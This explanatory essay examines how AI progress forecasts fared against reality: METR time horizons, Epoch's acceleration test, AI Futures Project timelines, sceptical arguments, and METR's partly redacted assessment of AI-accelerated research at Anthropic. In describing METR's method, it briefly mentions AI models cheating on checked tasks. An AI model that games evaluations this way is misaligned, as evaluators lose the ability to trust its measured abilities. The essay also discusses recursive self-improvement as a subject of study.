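Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many shorter-term predictions can now be checked. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with the other panelists'.

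| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists were less optimistic | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
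| Longest 80% time horizon of any AI model | Most: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts for the two benchmarks were the least accurate. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI had scored more than double Todd's forecast a year before the deadline, and most people had expected a lower score than he did.

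The forecasts about the length of tasks became outdated even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. METR published the new figure before the survey closed, so progress the panel had expected to take eight months happened within three weeks.

Panellists also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. The experts' median was 2030, which is puzzling given their forecast for the end of 2026. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, but allowed at least three years for it to rise from 3.4 to eight hours, though both increases are slightly more than a doubling. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, but as a group the experts were predicting that progress would slow abruptly at the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a gentler slowdown, and the public said 2037.

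Todd says he made errors because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the speedup in AI progress in 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace.

He also misjudged how scores on a hard benchmark rise. Low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half, while one who doubles the score each time will predict 32%. Scores can't keep doubling because they stop at 100%, but by the time that limit slows their growth, the forecaster who adds will be far behind.

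The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Better reasoning by AI models raises scores in mathematics and programming, lets agents complete longer tasks, and makes the products easier to sell. A forecaster who underestimated the improvement in reasoning would get all five questions wrong in the same direction. Todd counts three of his formal forecasts inside the range he had given and two outside. With 80% ranges and unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, and more often if the questions were related.

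Scoring forecasts before they are due also biases the count toward underestimates. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be judged too low if AI had passed it, but it could not yet be judged too high, because AI still had two months to reach it. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he suspects is too optimistic, could not yet be counted as an overestimate for this reason. The bias can't explain the largest misses, though. A LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% at the end of 2025 had already beaten the 2026 forecasts by so much that no later result could have made them accurate.

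### The unsolved mathematics problem

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that AI agents found the proof and a computer has checked it.

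A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought a solution by 2026 was possible. If they saw a 50% chance by 2054, and the same chance each year until a solution came, that works out at 2.4% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. A single solution that early might have been luck. But Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which luck can't explain. The researchers had misjudged how close AI was to doing original mathematics in general.

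Many others did not expect it either. Sarma and colleagues describe LEAP's experts as split over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem even by 2040. Even Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

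In mathematics, the gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea turned out to be small. Todd had reasonably expected a larger gap, since a model might learn to reproduce known techniques without inventing new ones. The gap may be larger in fields where answers are harder to check than proofs.

### Who did best

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but not by much. Someone who expected an advance they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. He also counts the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though even it put the largest AI company's annual revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, when it was around $65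 billion.

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked four of the five settled predictions it tracked as wrong by September 2026. Three came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

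The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The website marks a prediction as missed if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, whether it happens three months or thirty years later. Todd cares about the size of the error. A company leader whose predictions are always six months too early would fail the website's test every time but still be a better guide than a researcher whose predictions are 28 years too late. The website also grades the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, and moderate ones rarely get much attention.

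The ranking may change. The superforecasters were initially among the most sceptical members of LEAP, but by spring 2026 they had changed their minds more than the experts had, and they now expect both AGI and eight-hour tasks slightly sooner than the experts do. Much of their skill lies in not overreacting to news. That works well in geopolitics, where most things stay roughly as they are, but it makes them less accurate when a trend speeds up. They may have learned this about AI by now. If so, their next forecasts should be better than their last ones.

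Company leaders know about unreleased models, which helps them forecast a few months ahead, but they also have products to sell. Their recent forecasts may have done well because they had good information, or only because progress was fast and they were optimistic. A year of slow progress would help show which explanation is right.

### Right about the economy

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

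Some forecasters who predicted a small economic effect may have been right for the wrong reason. If they expected little effect because they thought AI would improve slowly, they were wrong about the cause, since AI improved quickly and the effect was still small. A better test is whether anyone predicted both fast progress and a small economic effect. Todd came closer to this than most, and one would also expect this combination from Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion.

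### From benchmarks to AGI dates

The forecasting errors may mean that AGI will also come sooner than the surveys suggest, but that depends on why the forecasts were wrong. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2046, twenty years away, and then finds that progress is one and a half times as fast as they had assumed. If AGI only requires more of the same progress, the wait shrinks to about thirteen years, which moves the date to 2039 or 2040. But the date might not move at all if AGI depends on an ability that benchmarks don't measure, such as learning a job over many months.

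The limited long-range record is poor. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Torres cites a 2012 study, apparently the one by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than those of the public. In Todd's comparison, the experts clearly beat the public, but only over a year or two and on questions with a measured trend behind them. Experts in 2012 had few such trends to extrapolate from. A researcher who can predict next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into what AI will be like in 2045.

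Todd also has a stake in the finding that everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025, he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and people accused him of falling for hype, so the finding vindicates him. He chose which of his informal claims to grade and decided whether each was on track. But he reports his worst misses along with the rest, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

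The forecasters with the shortest timelines have meanwhile shortened them further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all now thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is a narrower milestone than the AGI that LEAP's experts date to 2050, and both forecasts could be right if AI took over research long before it could do every office job. But it seems unlikely that AI could do its own research for two decades without learning to do the remaining office jobs, so one of the two groups has probably made a large mistake.

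## Extrapolating trends towards autonomous agents

The AI Futures Project gets its early dates mostly by extrapolating trends. The trend it has used longest is METR's time horizon, which measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Progress from one-hour to one-day tasks is easier to relate to a job than a rise from 60% to 75% on a benchmark.

### How METR measures a time horizon

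Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a computer can check the result.
2. Pay skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Take the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
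3. Have the AI model attempt each task six times, and check for runs in which it cheated.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

- p is the chance of success.
- t is how long the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
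- β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.7. The model then has a 67% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its chance on a one-hour task is 80%, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A model's chance of success on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

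METR also warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day of an employee's work. The people it times are new to each project, so they need longer than someone who knows the code. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR found that the longest 50% time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows the doubling times.

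| Period | Original tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. The more recent estimates differ because the new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones look stronger. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Estimates for short periods are even less stable. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

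Part of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. It finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through this range during 2024 and early 2025, which makes progress in that period look faster than it was.

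The fast pace continued on harder tasks, though. On the larger set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. Both models were already past the easier tasks, and the increase between them is equivalent to a doubling every 3.7 months.

The doubling time is also more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the timings could more than double or halve them. An error that affects every task equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR recruited better people for the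 harder tasks, the slope would be wrong too, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The newest models are the hardest to measure because they succeed at most of the tasks and METR has few human timings for the long ones. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

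*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a new version that METR released on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months.

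### From a working week to a working year

A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year. Growth from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. Starting from a 40-hour week, the increase is a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait from 16 hours | Wait from 40 hours | Date if the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 months | 40 months | March 2030 |
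| 4 months | 28 months | 23 months | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | 20 months | July 2028 |

The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours instead of 40, the date would be one doubling later, which is less than four months at the latest pace. A return to the seven-month doubling time would delay it by more than a year and a half.

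The forecast also depends on the required success rate. The record time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in June 2029.

Growth could slow down or speed up. AI companies have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can increase that share quickly only while it is a small part of their total computing budget, so the doubling time could rise back towards seven months. METR's November figures show no such slowdown. Progress could also become faster if AI does more of the research.

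### Epoch's test for acceleration

A curve that fits past data well may still predict badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted results that Epoch had held back. It used four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate
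- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Two others allowed for a break in the trend. One fitted separate lines to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and to other models, and the other used the data to estimate whether and when a break occurred. The remaining five curves accelerated smoothly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a definite date.

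For time horizons, Epoch first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the following six months. It then added the remaining models one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions after each, and compared the average sizes of the errors. Epoch also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve did best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The exception was WeirdML. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

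The WeirdML result might mean that the acceleration is narrow. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in training. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The measures that did speed up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch does not assume that progress on other kinds of work has sped up as much.

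Epoch could not tell whether progress jumped once to a faster constant pace or is still speeding up, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as a single jump. These curves look similar over six months but give very different dates over three years.

### How the AI Futures Model works

METR's trend describes how able AI is at certain tasks. To forecast automated research, a forecaster also has to decide how much ability is enough and what happens once AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company to answer both questions:

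1. Start with projections for how fast the company's computing power and research staff will grow.
2. Multiply the computing power used for training by the efficiency of the training methods. The result is called effective compute. A company with four times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.
3. Use effective compute to estimate how much coding AI can do. The forecaster chooses the level at which AI counts as an Automated Coder.
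4. Let better coding speed up experiments. The gain is limited, because experiments also need computing power.
5. Let higher effective compute improve the AI's research taste, so that the company chooses more useful experiments.
6. Use the resulting discoveries to make training more efficient. This raises effective compute, and the process starts again from step 3.

Each discovery makes AI better at finding the next one, but the remaining discoveries are harder to find. Whether this loop speeds up progress or peters out depends on which effect is stronger.

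The choice of level in step 3 largely determines the forecast date for the Automated Coder. At first, the forecasters chose a time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need and used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required to reach it. They admit that nobody knows the right horizon, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can manage will take less time than the one before. One argument for this is that an AI able to manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total. Epoch's test could neither confirm nor rule out this kind of growth, which is called superexponential.

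### The April and August forecasts

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives four main reasons. The group switched to METR's larger set of tasks and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

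A simplified calculation shows how much Kokotajlo's last two changes matter. The longest 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours.

| Required horizon | First doubling | Later doublings | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 5.5 months | Same | 66 months | October 2031 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 4 months | Same | 42 months | September 2029 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 4 months | Each 10% shorter | 27 months | June 2028 |

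His changes move the date about two years earlier. Assuming that growth will speed up moves it more than a year earlier still, although the evidence for that assumption is much weaker. The full model is more complicated but is sensitive to the same choices.

The AI Futures Project had also noticed coding agents becoming much more popular. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the group did, but the group gave their opinions only a little weight.

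By August, the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two other ways to set the level in step 3, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers. The group prefers uplift. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

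Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and d is the number of months it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed due to AI. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and d is 5 months. With these values, AI would become an Automated Coder in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

This calculation is less sensitive to today's uplift than one might expect. If AI currently makes engineers only 4% faster, about the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, the date is spring 2030. But a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it until early 2030, even with today's uplift at 2.

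The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, and METR's research shows how badly people can misjudge this. The AI Futures Project replies that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate much. That is true, but the exaggeration might have grown, because enthusiasm for AI has grown along with its abilities. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months even though the surveys suggest about three and a half, partly because other researchers he respects expect slower growth.

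The August medians and 80% intervals for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that nobody slows development down, so they are not perfectly comparable with some earlier ones. The group also changed its forecasting model so that a company must train a new AI model before it benefits from better methods. This change makes an extremely rapid jump from automated coding to superintelligence less likely.

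The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave surprisingly similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because all three methods extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress and will all be wrong if it slows.

### How reality compares with AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast, is a story about an imaginary AI company from 2025 onwards. It gives specific dates and numbers so that others can check it. The company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which development races on and one in which it slows down.

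In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first months of the story with what had happened. Progress that took fifteen months instead of the predicted ten, for example, counted as 67% of the predicted pace. The paper's estimate of the overall pace was about 65%. Counting each prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the 65% figure a better guide. Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

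They raised their estimate to about 75% of the story's pace in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August. At 65%, the events the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, they would run from about June 2027 to September 2028. By November, with new evidence from inside Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all.

The grades are self-assigned, but the numbers and method are public. A more serious limitation is that few of the story's boldest predictions can be checked yet. Its predictions for the period so far are mainly that known trends would continue. Its prediction that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year depends on how much AI can speed up research, and benchmark scores from 2025 do little to test this.

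### The case for several more decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in a 2025 essay that AI would need about twenty years to automate all remote work, though he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. Automating all remote work is a much broader milestone than the Automated Coder, but Erdil also rejects the idea that AI could take over AI research long before it can do most other office jobs.

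No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil extrapolates from revenue. He estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs that can be done remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled only about twice since 2000.

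Nvidia's growth has not slowed much so far. Erdil put spending on its data-centre chips at about $100 billion for 2024. He noted that Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a steady amount since early 2023, which would have brought the annual rate to about $240 billion by early 2026. Doubling every year would have brought it to about $325 billion. Nvidia's actual data-centre sales came to $75.2 billion in one quarter, an annual rate of $301 billion. This counts against linear growth, but it hardly affects his main point, because the internet companies kept doubling their revenue for ten years before they slowed.

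Erdil's next argument relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains good at seeing, moving and coping with a changing environment, but hardly any time to make them good at arithmetic. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil estimates that they are about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that brains do well.

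AI agents might not be cheap. If they initially need as much computing power as a human brain to do the same work, companies will have to build far more chips. Erdil assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the brains of everyone on Earth together perform roughly 10²⁵. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or 1/2,500 of that total.

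This argument is much stronger for the whole economy than for AI research. By Erdil's own figures, those chips already matched four million brains, far more than the number of researchers at any AI company. A shortage of computing power could delay the automation of office work for many years without preventing an AI company from automating its own research. METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete is consistent with Erdil's estimate, and agents that fast could well be useful researchers.

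Erdil's stronger argument against early automation of research is that the job is messier than benchmarks suggest. Several results from late 2026 support him. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, as its own staff do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

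The gap appears inside AI companies too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The best models had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

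Even a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of only about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap has been widening. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He used estimates from a general index instead of direct measurements by METR, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, could be further ahead. Some of the tasks employees gave to AI may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, even a perfect worker could not have succeeded 80% of the time.

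Models are improving at judgement as well. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". One step on a rough scale is too little to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Erdil was right that success at clean, checkable tasks would overstate how well AI does real research, but it is less clear that the remaining gap will take decades to close.

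He also expected automated research to run short of computing power for experiments. He gave only a 10% chance that, within the next decade, software would advance ten times as fast for several months while the supply of computing power grew little. Benchmarks can't settle this, because it depends on what happens when researchers get much more help but the same number of chips.

### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

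Yann LeCun's objection is more fundamental than Erdil's. He thinks that models that generate text one token at a time will not come to understand the physical world or be able to plan, no matter how much computing power they use.

LeCun has also argued in public talks that these models' mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from an error, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps correctly but less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

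Agents avoid this problem by running their code, noticing failures, and trying again. An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long task if it corrects most of them. The growth of time horizons from a few minutes to a working week is strong evidence that errors do not accumulate the way LeCun described, at least when the agent can check its work. The AI proof of the Navier–Stokes problem is also hard to reconcile with the claim that such models can't plan, unless planning means something narrower than usual.

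However, new ideas mattered as well as model size. Epoch's faster trend began with reasoning models, which combined heavy use of reinforcement learning with more computation for each answer. This only partly supports LeCun, because reasoning models still produce text piece by piece, and he had said that an entirely different design would be necessary.

These results leave LeCun's claims about the physical world largely intact. Writing software and proving theorems require little sensory experience, so success at them doesn't show that a model could work at a laboratory bench or repair a boiler. Even if he is right, the AI Futures Project could also be right about the Automated Coder, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers.

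## Measurements of AI research automation inside companies

AI companies know far more about how much of their research is done by AI than outsiders can learn from benchmarks. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look at some of its evidence on this. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

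Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

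### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

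The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, however, raises the concern that Anthropic may tune its models to its own internal benchmarks. It also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been unusually large, so progress could slow again. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

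The unreleased models matter a great deal here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the old pace. The scores of later internal models make that hard to believe. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

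METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

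Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers can check the evidence that progress has sped up more easily than the evidence that AI caused it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

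The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

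In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

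### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to work out how much faster algorithms must be improving. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, which means that the growth rates of the two add together. If AI has not changed the growth of training compute, better algorithms must account for all the extra progress:

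a = 1 + (A − 1) ÷ s

- a is how many times faster algorithms are improving.
- A is how many times faster overall progress is because of AI.
- s is the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms.

If algorithms provided half of earlier progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace; if they provided two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.

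The second step is to work out how much extra labour this requires. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of discovery. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas:

rate of discovery = L^w × E^(1−w)

Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, giving each a weight of ½. If computing power grows no faster than before, labour must then speed up by 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup in algorithms.

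The answer changes a lot if experiments matter more than labour. The table shows the required speedup in labour for different weights.

| Weight of labour | Algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ (labour matters more) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| ½ (Cotra's assumption) | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| ⅓ (experiments matter more) | 3.4 | 8 | 27 |
| ¼ | 5.1 | 16 | 81 |

It is hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic is working 81 times as fast. If labour had such a low weight, a more likely explanation would be that METR had overestimated AI's contribution or that AI was helping in some other way. For example, AI could write faster training code so that each experiment takes less computing time, which is equivalent to having more computing power. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test that measures how much each new model can speed up such code. The best result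 rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. The gain on real training code is probably much smaller, but even a modest one would reduce the labour speedup that Cotra's calculation requires.

The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If every discovery needs a fixed number of experiments, extra labour would achieve nothing beyond a certain point.

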